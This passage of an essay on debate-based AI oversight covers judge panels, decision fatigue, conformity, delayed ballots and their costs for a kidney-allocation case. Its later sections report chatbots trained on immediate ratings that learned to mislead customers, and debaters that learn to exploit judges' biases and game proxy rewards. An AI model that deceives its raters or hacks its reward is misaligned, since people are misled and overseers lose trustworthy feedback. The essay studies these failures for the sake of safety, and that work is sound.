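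Members of a Delphi panel nearly always converge. Researchers can later check whether a panel's forecast was right, but they have no outcome to check its answer to the kidney question against. They can see only that the judges converged, which might be because a good reason persuaded them or because they were tired of disagreeing.

### Setting up a panel

For most purposes, three judges are a sensible start. In the model experiments, going from three to seven brought no reliable gain under any procedure. Larger panels help less when judges share the same biases. If r is the average correlation between judges' errors, averaging the ratings of n judges is worth as much as averaging

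n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.3, three judges are worth 1.9 independent judges and seven are worth 2.5. However many the designer recruits, the total can never exceed 3.3. The money would often be better spent on judging more debates, unless the aim is to measure how divided people are, in which case a panel of three tells the designer very little.

The formula also shows why diversity matters, since people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistakes. For the kidney case, the designer could recruit people of different ages, including some who know transplant medicine or have waited for an organ. Choosing people for their opinions on the case would let the designer decide the result in advance. With model judges, the designer should at least use several different models, because seven copies of one model are close to a single judge answering seven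 times.

Every judge should record a private verdict before hearing from anyone else on the panel. This takes almost no effort, and an independent verdict can't be obtained once discussion has begun. The case for keeping judges anonymous during the discussion is less clear. Anonymity protects them from embarrassment and the influence of status, but the others need to know when a judge is speaking from experience, such as six years on dialysis, because that experience is evidence.

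Requiring consensus is hard to justify if the aim is to find each judge's reflective verdict, since it roughly doubled how often the minority gave way in the model panels. But Arvan argues in *The Dark Side of Morality* that people become polarised partly because they think of moral truths as things to discover, and that it would be better to think of them as created by negotiating compromises. On that view, agreement among the judges would be the goal itself rather than a stand-in. A hospital that needs a policy its staff will accept might reasonably take that view. A developer collecting verdicts to train a reward predictor should not record a compromise as though every judge had reached it independently.

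The safest arrangement is a private vote, then a discussion or a Delphi exchange, then another private vote. The designer should keep both sets of verdicts and have some panels vote twice without any exchange in between, as a baseline. If 20% of judges reverse their verdicts after talking and 12% reverse without talking, the slip formula gives an estimate of about 11% who really changed their minds. The designer can then decide whether that is worth the effort of getting everyone together, and can return to the first votes if the changes turn out to be conformity.

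## Telling reflection from fatigue and from conformity

A judge who changes her kidney verdict during a panel discussion may have heard a good reason or disliked being the only one to disagree. If the discussion came at the end of a three-hour session, she may also have been too tired to argue. The recorded verdict is the same in every case, so to tell these explanations apart, the designer has to measure other things and work out beforehand what each explanation predicts.

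| Measure | Reflection | Fatigue | Conformity | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Often longer | Usually shorter, sometimes longer | Short when the judge follows the majority | Little change |
| Number of factors used | Rises or falls, and the judge can say why | Falls | Shrinks to what the group talked about | Falls to the most memorable ones |
| Sensitivity to argument strength | High | Low | Low; the number of people on each side matters more | Low until the judge rereads |
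| Private and public answers | Same | Same | Often differ | Same |
| Agreement between separate groups | Groups move the same way | Groups drift to the same easy answer | Each group moves towards its own majority | Groups drift back to their starting views |
| Verdict a week later | Mostly lasts | Changes back after rest | Often changes back, but may last | Has drifted; rereading restores it |

None of these predictions is reliable enough to use alone. The most useful measures are those for which one explanation predicts a different result from the others. For instance, a gap between private and public answers points to conformity, and a verdict that returns once the judge rereads the transcript points to forgetting. Response time is the least useful, because a tired judge may skim the transcript or need longer to take it in. The number of factors is also ambiguous, since the people who made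 repeated kidney choices may have narrowed their reasons because they were bored or because they had worked out what mattered to them.

### Parole decisions before lunch

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people and so makes their later decisions worse. The most famous evidence for it comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 parole board rulings by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, for about six minutes each, and a morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The figure fell to nearly zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65% after the break.

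Danziger and his co-authors suspected that tired judges fall back on the easiest answer, leaving things as they are. Favourable rulings did seem to require more work. They took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

The pattern is evidence of fatigue only if weak cases don't tend to come late in a session. Danziger and colleagues argued that they don't, because the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disagreed in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and others involved in the hearings, and examined 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days. They found that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session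 and were less likely to get parole. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it was as steep.

Glöckner's own objection applies even if the cases come in random order. Imagine a judge who never tires and who wants to finish before lunch. With five minutes left, she starts another case only if it looks short. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of the cases that will end favourably are short enough, compared with 46% of those that will end unfavourably. Since 36% of all cases end favourably, the favourable share of the cases she still hears is

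(.36 × .12) / (.36 × .12 + .64 × .46) ≈ .13

The simulated judge decided every case on its merits, but she postponed long cases to the start of the next session, which raised the share of favourable rulings there. Her favourable share declined and recovered much as the real judges' did.

This explanation requires judges to guess which cases will be long, and Danziger and colleagues say that judges had no details of the cases in advance. But Glöckner also found a decline in favorable rulings when he simulated a judge with no foresight, dropped the last 5% of each session's data as the original team had, and let each ruling correlate slightly with the one before.

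The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% is more than twice what psychologists conventionally call a large effect, whereas when 23 laboratories repeated an experiment on mental depletion, they found almost no effect. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, writing in Nautilus, argues that an effect this large can't have a psychological cause and that people should stop citing it. The criticisms make it unlikely that fatigue explains most of the decline, though it could explain a smaller part.

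The dispute matters to anyone choosing between human and AI judges. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) notes that writers on AI in law often cite the hungry judges study to defend automated decision aids, and warns that the evidence is too doubtful to support this. A developer who wants to replace tired people with language models should first check that those people do judge worse when tired.

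### Nurses at the end of a shift

A much better test found no sign of decision fatigue. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish telephone service, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone on a five-level scale. A journal had accepted the team's plan before they could see the data, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis showed an effect.

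The test compares nurses whose shifts overlap in the early afternoon, when some are finishing a morning shift, others are just starting, and both take calls from the same queue. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for a little over half an hour and handled about four. The team predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own usual rating for that type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent out of caution. The team also tested these predictions on busy runs of calls just before and just after a break.

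| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Odds of giving the usual rating | × 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 |
| End of shift against start | Urgency, in standard deviations | +0.05 | −0.002 to 0.10 |
| Before a break against after | Odds of giving the usual rating | × 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 |
| Before a break against after | Urgency, in standard deviations | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |

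Andersson and colleagues report that, on all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. That figure overstates how firmly they ruled out small effects, because their statistical model allowed for enormous effects of fatigue, which counts against the fatigue hypothesis whenever the real effect is tiny. The intervals in the table are easier to interpret. If a fresh nurse gives her usual rating half the time, a tired one might do so up to 55% of the time. Urgency ratings might rise by up to about a seventh of one level. Effects of that size would hardly matter to a debate designer, and they are far smaller than the drop in the parole data.

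The same data could easily be misread as evidence of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight, but people who ring at midnight may well be sicker, and other clinics have closed by then. Earlier studies of doctors could have the same problem. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, a 2026 study, cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids later in the day or shift.

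Debate judges may tire sooner than the nurses did. The nurses had professional training, software that guided them through each patient's symptoms, and a real patient on the phone, all of which an online judge lacks. The team also had no measure of whether the ratings were correct, so the nurses could have become less accurate without changing the average urgency they assigned.

The closest evidence on accuracy comes from financial analysts. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) describes a study of 605,835 company earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb as they issued more forecasts in a day. Like debate judges, analysts make one judgment after another at a desk, and researchers can later check their forecasts against the companies' actual earnings. But analysts can choose what to work on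 first. If they begin with the companies they know best, their later forecasts will be worse even if they never get tired.

The 23 articles in the review come mostly from healthcare and finance, and none is about people who answer surveys or label data for AI developers. Survey designers worry about straightlining, in which bored people near the end of a long questionnaire tick the same column all the way down. A debate judge could similarly always choose the first patient on the page or always agree with the last speaker.

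### Finding fatigue in a judging session

A debate designer controls the order in which judges read, which the people studying parole boards did not. If each judge reads eight debates in one sitting, with the kidney debate in a random position, judges who read it last will differ from those who read it first mainly in how much they have already read. Every judge should read the same number of debates, because judges who work until their time runs out will tend to finish on short transcripts, and the late verdicts will then differ from the early ones for the reason Glöckner described.

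A change in the average verdict wouldn't prove much, because an earlier debate (about school waiting lists, say) could have given judges an idea about the kidney case. Varying the quality of the arguments as well is more informative. In the invented results below, half of the judges read a strong argument for choosing the patient who has waited longer, and half read a weak one. The figures are the percentages of judges who chose that patient.

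| Position of the kidney debate | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of eight | 45 | 62 | 17 |
| Last of eight | 50 | 54 | 4 |

Judges at the end of the session barely distinguish a strong argument from a weak one, which fatigue predicts and reflection does not. If only the kidney debate had two versions, a designer would need about 1,850 judges for an 80% chance of detecting this drop from 17 points to 4. About 460 judges would be enough if all eight debates had strong and weak versions and rotated through the positions, because each judge's first two and last two verdicts could then count.

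Repeated questions are an easier check. Reading a whole debate twice in one sitting is tedious, so the designer can use short choices between pairs of patients. Each judge sees one pair twice near the start of the session and a different pair twice near the end, with the pairs swapped for half of the judges in case one is harder. Suppose judges reverse their choice 14% of the time on the early pair and 26% on the late one. By the slip formula, their chance of naming the wrong patient has risen from about 8% to 15%.

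A tired judge can also become more consistent, because choosing whoever comes first on the page takes little effort. The designer should switch the order of the patients when a pair comes up again. A judge who is following the page order will then choose the other patient, which will reveal her fatigue.

Attention checks can catch judges who aren't reading. After a debate, the designer can ask how long the older patient has waited, which anyone who read the transcript should know. These checks belong late in the session as well as early, since a judge who passes at the start may stop reading an hour later. Passing shows that a judge took in a fact, but not that she weighed it. The designer should also decide in advance what to do with the verdicts of people who fail. If judges who favour the younger patient get bored sooner, removing those who fail will change the result.

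None of these studies shows how many debates a person can judge well in one sitting. The nurses' results suggest that a few hours of varied, skilled work needn't do harm, but the analysts' results are a reason for more caution. A designer can start with two or three debates per session and lengthen them only if judges in a pilot still respond to argument strength at the end of a session.

### Two ways to follow a group

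Fatigue affects judges who work alone as well as those on panels, but judges conform only when they are with other people or have at least heard what others think. In the classic conformity experiments of the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student sat with a group of people who were secretly working for the experimenter. Everyone answered aloud, and the student answered after others had spoken. The right answer was obvious, but on 12 of the 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong one.

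People agreed with the group's wrong answer about a third of the time. When Asch asked them why, most said they thought they must have misjudged the lines or hadn't wanted to seem different from the group. A few seemed not to have noticed that their answers were wrong.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave names to the two main explanations. Normative influence leads people to do what others expect of them, and informational influence leads them to treat what others say as evidence about reality. A kidney judge is under normative influence if she votes with the majority to avoid an argument, and under informational influence if she does so because she thinks six careful people have probably noticed something she missed.

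To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with 101 students and varied how exposed they were. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, while lights supposedly showed the others' answers. Some students also wrote down their answer before learning the others' answers, either on an unsigned sheet they kept or on a signed one for the experimenter. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that students repeated the group's mistake.

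| Setting | Wrote nothing first | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |

Anonymity reduced errors by only about a sixth among students who wrote nothing first. Many students hadn't realised that the others couldn't tell who was answering, so they may still have felt watched, and the small reduction doesn't show that most of the influence was informational. Writing an answer down first made a much bigger difference. Writing protected students less when they used a pad that they wiped clean after every round, perhaps because no record remained.

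Another anonymous version offered theatre tickets to the members of the groups that made the fewest errors, but errors more than doubled, to 12.47. Nearly half of these students later mentioned feeling obligated to the rest of the group. Paying a panel of judges as a team, even for careful work, could make them more reluctant to disagree.

### Conformity about right and wrong

People conform to a group on moral questions, as they do when judging the length of a line. Kundu and Cummins (2013) applied Asch's method to moral dilemmas, with actors posing as the other participants, and found that people adjusted their spoken answers to fit the group. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality*, also found that people conformed in their moral judgments, and that the effect was greatest when the other people's presence was most noticeable.

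Debate judges will usually meet online, so the most relevant experiment is one run on Zoom. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2024) tested 120 adults on a set of moral dilemmas. Half answered alone, and half answered after four actors. In one dilemma, a surgeon learns that a colleague plans to let a patient in a coma die so that his organs can go to five accident victims. Participants said whether it was acceptable to stop the colleague, after all four actors had said no in the group condition. Overall, people moved towards the actors' answers, but the effect appeared on only half of the dilemmas.

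The actors gave verdicts without arguments, so better reasons can't explain the shift. But the comparison group answered without strangers listening, and an audience alone might change what people are willing to say. A comparison group that answered in front of the actors, but before hearing their verdicts, would have ruled this out.

Reading other people's verdicts can also shift a judge's own, though the evidence is mixed. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues cite several experiments in which statistics about other people's answers alone shifted moral judgments. They also note that Lisciandra's team found no conformity when participants only read the others' answers on a screen and typed their own. Moving a panel from a video call to a text chat may weaken the pressure to conform, but a designer can't assume the pressure will disappear.

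Conformity may also be stronger towards one side. Bostyn and Roets found that people conformed more to majorities who followed a moral rule than to majorities who favoured the greater good. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, point out that this experiment recorded people's judgments only after they had seen the majority's view, so it couldn't show who had changed their mind. They designed a new experiment that also takes people's first judgments into account. If the asymmetry is real, a majority who say that the hospital must respect the waiting list would attract more followers than an equally large majority who favour the younger patient. A designer who didn't know this could easily think that the arguments for the waiting list were better.

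### How long conformity lasts

If people only pretend to agree, their private opinion should not change. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014) tested this in *Conformity to the opinions of other people lasts for no more than 3 days*. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Chinese students rated the attractiveness of women's faces in 280 photographs on an eight-point scale. After each rating, they saw what they believed was the average rating from 200 other students. They rated the faces again after one, three or seven days, or after three months.

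The others' ratings still influenced the students up to three days later, but not after a week. The researchers conclude that the students' private opinions had changed, though only briefly, since someone who was only being polite would have no reason to keep it up for days. They told Medical Xpress (2014) that they didn't know why the effect lasted as long as it did.

The three-day limit may not apply to the kidney case. The study was small, with 22 students according to MindBlog's summary (2014), so a weaker effect could have lasted a week undetected. The students also had no arguments to remember, only average ratings of 280 faces, which nobody could remember for long. A judge who discussed one case with six people will probably remember what they decided. But the experiment suggests that a private ballot straight after a discussion comes too soon, because a judge may then sincerely hold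 an opinion that she picked up from the group and will lose within days.

Some conformity lasts much longer. In the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's experiments, people estimated how far a point of light had moved, although the movement was an illusion. In groups, their estimates gradually converged. The encyclopedia article *Social Influence* reports that they kept giving the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone. OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* says that informational influence normally produces a real and lasting change of opinion, whereas people under normative influence go along to belong. The kidney case resembles Sherif's light more than Asch's lines, because a judge can't see the answer by looking. Other people's verdicts may therefore have a lasting effect on her.

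### A private ballot a week later

A delayed private ballot is still a useful test of a panel's verdict. Judges vote with nobody present to please, and a week's delay is long enough for the kind of influence Huang and colleagues measured to fade. If most of the judges who switched during the discussion have switched back, the designer has reason to doubt the panel's verdict.

As with any delayed verdict, though, judges may switch back because they have forgotten a good argument, such as a colleague's account of six years on dialysis. To allow for this, the designer can have someone list the reasons raised in the discussion, without names or votes, and show the list to a random half of the judges before the delayed ballot.

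Suppose 30% of the judges who start in the minority switch to the majority's side during the discussion. The table shows how many would still be on that side a week later under four simplified explanations, leaving out ordinary noise.

| Why they switched | Straight after | A week later | A week later, after reading the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good reason that they remember | 30% | 30% | 30% |
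| A good reason that they forget | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Pressure that wears off | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Conformity that has become sincere | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The designer can use the list of reasons to tell forgetting from pressure if the list captures what was persuasive in the conversation. A bare summary of what dialysis is like may not persuade anyone. The delayed ballot can't distinguish a remembered reason from sincere conformity, however long the designer waits. The designer needs evidence from the discussion itself or from other panels to tell those two apart.

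### Separating the reasons from the votes

A designer can detect sincere conformity by varying what judges learn about one another. After a private vote, some judges see how many people chose each patient, some see the reasons without the count, some see both, and some see neither. Everyone then votes again. Suppose 8% of the minority switch after seeing neither and 18% after seeing only the count. The difference of about 10 percentage points is due to the count, since these judges saw no new arguments. If 20% switch after seeing only the reasons, the reasons had an effect of their own, and the designer can keep that effect by leaving out the count in future.

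Following the vote count can be reasonable, because other careful judges may well have noticed something, but it makes the panel's votes less informative. If three judges think the case through and four copy them, a seven-to-nothing verdict reflects only three people's thinking, and a reward predictor trained on it will be far too confident in the answer.

Separate panels on the same question provide another check, as long as the designer looks at more than the average. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of favouring the patient who has waited longer over a younger patient, and a hundred panels of five discuss the case. About 68 panels will start with a majority for the patient who has waited longer, and 32 with a majority for the younger one. If everyone then joins their panel's majority, overall support for the patient who has waited longer rises from 60% to 68%. The discussion appears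 to have favoured one side, although nobody has responded to a reason.

The 32 panels that began by favoring the younger patient show whether conformity or a good argument changed the votes. Conformity would make these panels more united, while a good argument for the waiting list should win over some of their members too. The designer should compare them with panels that vote twice without talking, because noise alone will make lopsided panels look more balanced the second time.

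Deutsch and Gerard's results are the strongest support for having judges record a private verdict before any discussion, but they also point to a risk. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the benefit of writing an answer down to a pressure to be consistent with oneself, which offset the pressure to agree with others. This helped their students because the first answer was nearly always right. A kidney judge whose first verdict was hasty may cling to it in the same way and reject a good reason to change it. The designer can make this less likely by calling the first vote a draft and promising that the other judges will never see it. As in the pilot for rebuttal rounds, a comparison group that skips the first vote will show whether early commitment affects the outcome.

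Judges should also submit their votes at the same time. In Asch's experiment and the one on Zoom, the participant answered after hearing several other people give the same answer. When judges on a panel speak in turn, the last one is in the same position, even if none of the others are actors.

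## Putting a judging procedure together: a worked example

Few designers could afford every check described so far, and some checks interfere with one another. The procedure below is one workable combination for the kidney case. It uses 200 judges who read the debate and 200 who don't. All prices and results in the example are invented.

1. Each judge reads the description of the two patients, privately chooses one and rates her confidence.
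2. She reads three rounds of debate and privately records her choice after each of the first two. Each debater speaks first for half of the judges.
3. After the third round she votes in a private ballot and writes a sentence or two explaining why.
4. As an optional step, a coordinator puts the judges in panels of five and sends each panel its members' reasons, without names or a count of the votes.
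5. Judges who took part in the exchange vote again in private.
6. A week later, each judge answers from memory. Only then does she see her earlier verdicts and say which one she stands by.

The 200 judges in the no-debate group read the same description and answer at the same points, except for the second ballot. In between, they read an unrelated article, so that they remember their first answer about as well as the judges who read the debate.

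### What each step costs

The table assumes that judges earn $15 an hour and that everyone comes back after a week. If a fifth of them didn't return, the designer would have to recruit 250 people per group to end up with 200.

| Step | Minutes per judge | Cost for 200 judges |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 5 | $250 |
| Reading three rounds | 15 | $750 |
| Verdicts after the first two rounds | 2 | $100 |
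| Private ballot with a reason | 3 | $150 |
| Exchange of reasons | 10 | $800, with $300 for coordinators |
| Second ballot | 2 | $100 |
| Verdict a week later | 6 | $700, with a $2 bonus for returning |
| No-debate group, all its steps | 31 | $1,950, with the same bonus |

The total is $4,800, or $24 for each judge who reads the debate. A judge who reads the case and the debate and votes once costs less than $6.

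The exchange of reasons and the second ballot should be cut first. Together they cost $900, and short discussions after the science debates did not improve accuracy. They also make the verdict given a week later harder to interpret, because if a judge has changed her mind, either the debaters' arguments or the panel's may have persuaded her.

The designer can next drop the verdicts after each round. They are useful in a pilot for deciding how many rounds to have, but afterwards they mostly give judges more chances to commit to an early answer. Dropping them from both groups saves $200.

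The designer can then halve the no-debate group. This loses little precision, because most of the uncertainty comes from the judges who read the debate. With the results below, the margin of error for the share of judges who changed their minds would rise from 9.6 to about 10.3 percentage points. After all three cuts, the total cost is $2,775.

The designer should keep the first verdict, because it takes little effort and can't be collected once the debate has begun. Apart from the exchange, the verdict a week later is the most demanding thing the designer asks of the judges after the debate. A designer with many debates to judge can collect it for only some of them, but a designer with a single question has no good substitute for it.

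### How many judges changed their minds, and for how long

Suppose the designer has dropped the exchange of reasons. Of the 200 judges who read the debate, 60 (30%) choose a different patient in the private ballot than they did at the start. In the no-debate group, 28 of 200 (14%) do the same. A week later, 36 of the 60 judges who reversed still hold their new verdict.

The slip formula from the discussion of repeated judging gives the share who really changed their minds:

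(.30 − .14) / (1 − 2 × .14) = .16 / .72 ≈ .22

That is about 44 judges. The other 156 kept their original leaning, though some of them named the wrong patient once and so appear among the 60.

To find out how many of the changes lasted, the designer works out for two extreme cases how many judges would reverse their verdict and then keep the new one. A baseline of 14% corresponds to a slip rate e of about .076.

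If every change lasted, a judge who really changed would reverse and keep her new verdict when she slipped on none of the three occasions, or on all of them. The probability is

(1 − e)³ + e³ ≈ .79

so about 35 of the 44 would do so. A judge who never changed can produce the same pattern by slipping only the first time, or on both later occasions. The probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e) ≈ .07

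which adds about 11 of the 156. The expected total is 46.

If no change lasted, the 44 judges would be back to their original leaning after a week, and they too could show this pattern only through slips. The probability of that is again .07, so about 3 of them would show it. Adding the same 11 from the rest gives a total of 14.

| | Judges who really changed (44) | Judges who didn't (156) | Total keeping a new verdict |
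|---|---|---|---|
| If every change lasted | 35 | 11 | 46 |
| If no change lasted | 3 | 11 | 14 |

The observed number, 36, lies between the two totals, at

(36 − 14) / (46 − 14) = 22 / 32 ≈ .69

Roughly 69% of the real changes, or about 31 of the 44, lasted a week. The simple percentage, 36 out of 60, is lower, at 60%, because it counts some reversals that were only noise as real changes that faded.

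Neither estimate is precise. With 200 judges in each group, the 95% range is about 13% to 32% for the share who changed their minds, and about 45% to 93% for how much of that change lasted.

The slip model could also be wrong. Suppose the debate persuaded nobody but left 89 of the 200 judges so torn that they answered at random from then on, while the others slipped at the usual rate. About 60 judges would still reverse after the debate, and about 30 of those would keep the new verdict by chance. With so few judges, 36 is too close to 30 to rule this out.

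The 140 judges who did not reverse after the debate provide a better test. Under the slip model, about 14 of them should switch patients by the following week, compared with about 30 if the debate left many judges answering at random. Under the same model, about half of the 28 judges who reversed in the no-debate group should return to their first verdict a week later. If 24 of the 28 keep their new verdict instead, many of them probably changed their minds without a debate, and the baseline is too high.

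Even if the model passes both checks, the 69% measures only whether the changes lasted. It doesn't show that the 31 lasting changes were improvements, or that the 13 or so that faded were mistakes.

### Predicting the delayed verdict

A developer who uses verdicts as a reward may need thousands of them and can't pause training for a week to get each one. The developer can instead collect delayed verdicts for a random sample of debates and train a model to predict them from the transcript and the judge's immediate verdict, confidence and reason, which are all available straight away.

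Suppose judges have voted on 5,000 debates about different pairs of kidney patients. At $3.50 each, one delayed verdict per debate would cost $17,500, but a sample of 1,000 would cost $3,500. The developer trains the predictor on 800 of these verdicts and holds back 200 to test it. On those 200, the predicted chance that the patient who has waited longer wins averages 57%, but judges chose that patient in only 51% of their delayed verdicts. If the average prediction for all 5,000 debates is 58%, subtracting this 6-point gap gives a better estimate of 52%. The correction is uncertain by up to 7 points. It also corrects only the average, while a debater's reward depends on the prediction for its own debate.

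Slips limit how well any predictor can match single verdicts, and predictors also go out of date. Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on people's kidney choices made more errors over time for the participants whose answers and ways of deciding were both unstable. The developer would have to keep collecting new delayed verdicts, and would still have to decide whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, or neither, a question those researchers raise.

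### Feedback with hindsight

An experiment on shopping advice shows how much better later feedback can be when the person has learned something in the meantime. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. They argued that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and that the model can influence this prediction, so training rewards the model for making people optimistic.

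Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome first. The two kinds of rating estimate different things:

- An immediate rating reflects the value a person expects, given what she believes after talking to the model.
- A hindsight rating reflects the value of outcomes drawn from a simulator that has not seen the conversation.

The simulator may be inaccurate, but the model can't change its predictions by flattering or misleading the customer, so it gains nothing by trying.

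In the main task, a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a feature she needed scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. If the cheapest suitable television cost $400 and she bought one for $500, she scored 0.8. Liang and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from a larger model that played the customer. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

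The team then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight away (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction with hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers could not tell the two chatbots apart at the time, so immediate ratings would have missed the problem entirely.

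The result supports giving judges more information, which is different from giving them more time. Learning that her television isn't 8K settles the matter for a customer, but a judge deciding who gets a kidney learns nothing new by waiting a week, and no later event will show her which patient should have had it. A simulator could show her how long each patient might live and whether the patient who was passed over found another match. That would help with the factual questions, but it could also mislead her. If the simulated younger patient died in a car accident after two years, the judge might wrongly conclude that choosing that patient had been a mistake. Showing a range of outcomes for both choices would reduce this risk.

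### Simulating a public that deliberates

Another way to make an expensive stand-in cheap is to simulate the people. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggested this in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023). He wanted AI systems to answer contested questions as a small, varied group of citizens would after deliberating. Running such a group with real people costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI systems face far too many contested questions to convene one for each. He estimated that the cheap language model of the time produced text for about a two-hundredth of what it would cost to pay the fastest typist the US minimum wage.

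Developers first collect questions about values, such as how a chatbot should respond to a sensitive request. They then record people from different backgrounds deliberating about these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped her views. Next, the developers train a language model to imitate each participant, given what she wrote. For a new question, they run several copies of the model, each given a different background, let them deliberate, and combine the results by compromise or by vote.

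In the kidney case, a developer could record some of the human panels and use simulated panels for thousands of similar cases. Leike proposed three ways to check the imitation. The first is the ordinary training measure, which he thought uninformative because it mostly tests whether the model reproduces people's wording. The second is to ask the participants to rate how well the model represents them. The third is to compare the decisions of simulated and real groups, which is the best check but also the most expensive. He recommended continuing this comparison after deployment, and rerunning simulations with different members to see how much the result depends on who takes part.

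He listed several objections himself: language models reproduce stereotypes, the method of combining views can determine the result, and nobody is accountable for a decision that no person made. He also objected that most people would not take part directly or understand the technology. He described the proposal as a cheap approximation to democratic institutions and wanted people to remain involved in important decisions.

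For a debate designer, the most serious problem on Leike's list is that models of the time were bad at simulating people who learn about a subject and change their minds, which is the process a reflective verdict depends on. A simulated judge who keeps the opinions in her one-page biography, whatever the debaters say, would reproduce what people thought before the debate. Making the simulated people more intelligent may not help, because education tends to change people's values, and Leike saw no obvious way to do one without the other. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but a developer would still have to show that simulated judges change their verdicts when real ones do. The developer could test this with the 200 judges in the worked example. If 22% of the real judges changed their minds and only 5% of the simulated ones did, the simulation would be useless for this purpose, even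 if it predicted the first verdicts perfectly.

Later work has consulted a real public about rules rather than individual cases, which takes far fewer decisions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a language model trained on principles gathered from a representative sample of American adults. Leike had thought a democratic process could write a set of principles but couldn't judge every case to which a developer applies them. A public principle such as "treat patients fairly" leaves the kidney case undecided, because each debater will claim to be defending fairness.

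Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method with a similar name, in which developers write down the values they want and have a model think hard about how those values apply to borderline requests. This method doesn't involve the public.

### Debaters who learn to exploit the judge

So far, the debaters in the example have learned nothing from the verdicts. Once a developer rewards them for winning, they will learn to use whatever wins, including arguments that work only because of a weakness in the judge. This is called *judge hacking*.

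Judges' weaknesses are fairly easy to find. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports on 196 written verdicts from debates in which one side used an argument built to exploit a bias. Judges sided with that debater 62% of the time. The percentage doesn't show how much that argument contributed, but a debater in training would still have reason to try it again. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but the sample was small, and moral debates offer little physical evidence.

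Training makes such weaknesses matter more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also trained a model to solve mathematical problems without a critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. This is good evidence that an opponent protects the judge. But the researchers could see the decline only because they had an answer key. A moral debate has no answer key, so rising approval might mean that the arguments were improving or that the debaters were exploiting the judge, and the developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

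Replacing the immediate verdict with another stand-in changes which weakness pays. The table lists predictions rather than findings.

| Stand-in used as the reward | What debaters could learn to do |
|---|---|
| Verdict straight after the debate | Upset the judge, or save a false claim for the last speech |
| Verdict a week later | Use vivid stories and simple figures that outlast the objections to them |
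| Fewest reversals | Appeal to opinions the judge already holds firmly |
| Agreement within a panel | Offer reasons that are easy to repeat and awkward to oppose |
| A model's prediction of the delayed verdict | Copy wording the model associates with lasting verdicts, even if it persuades no person |

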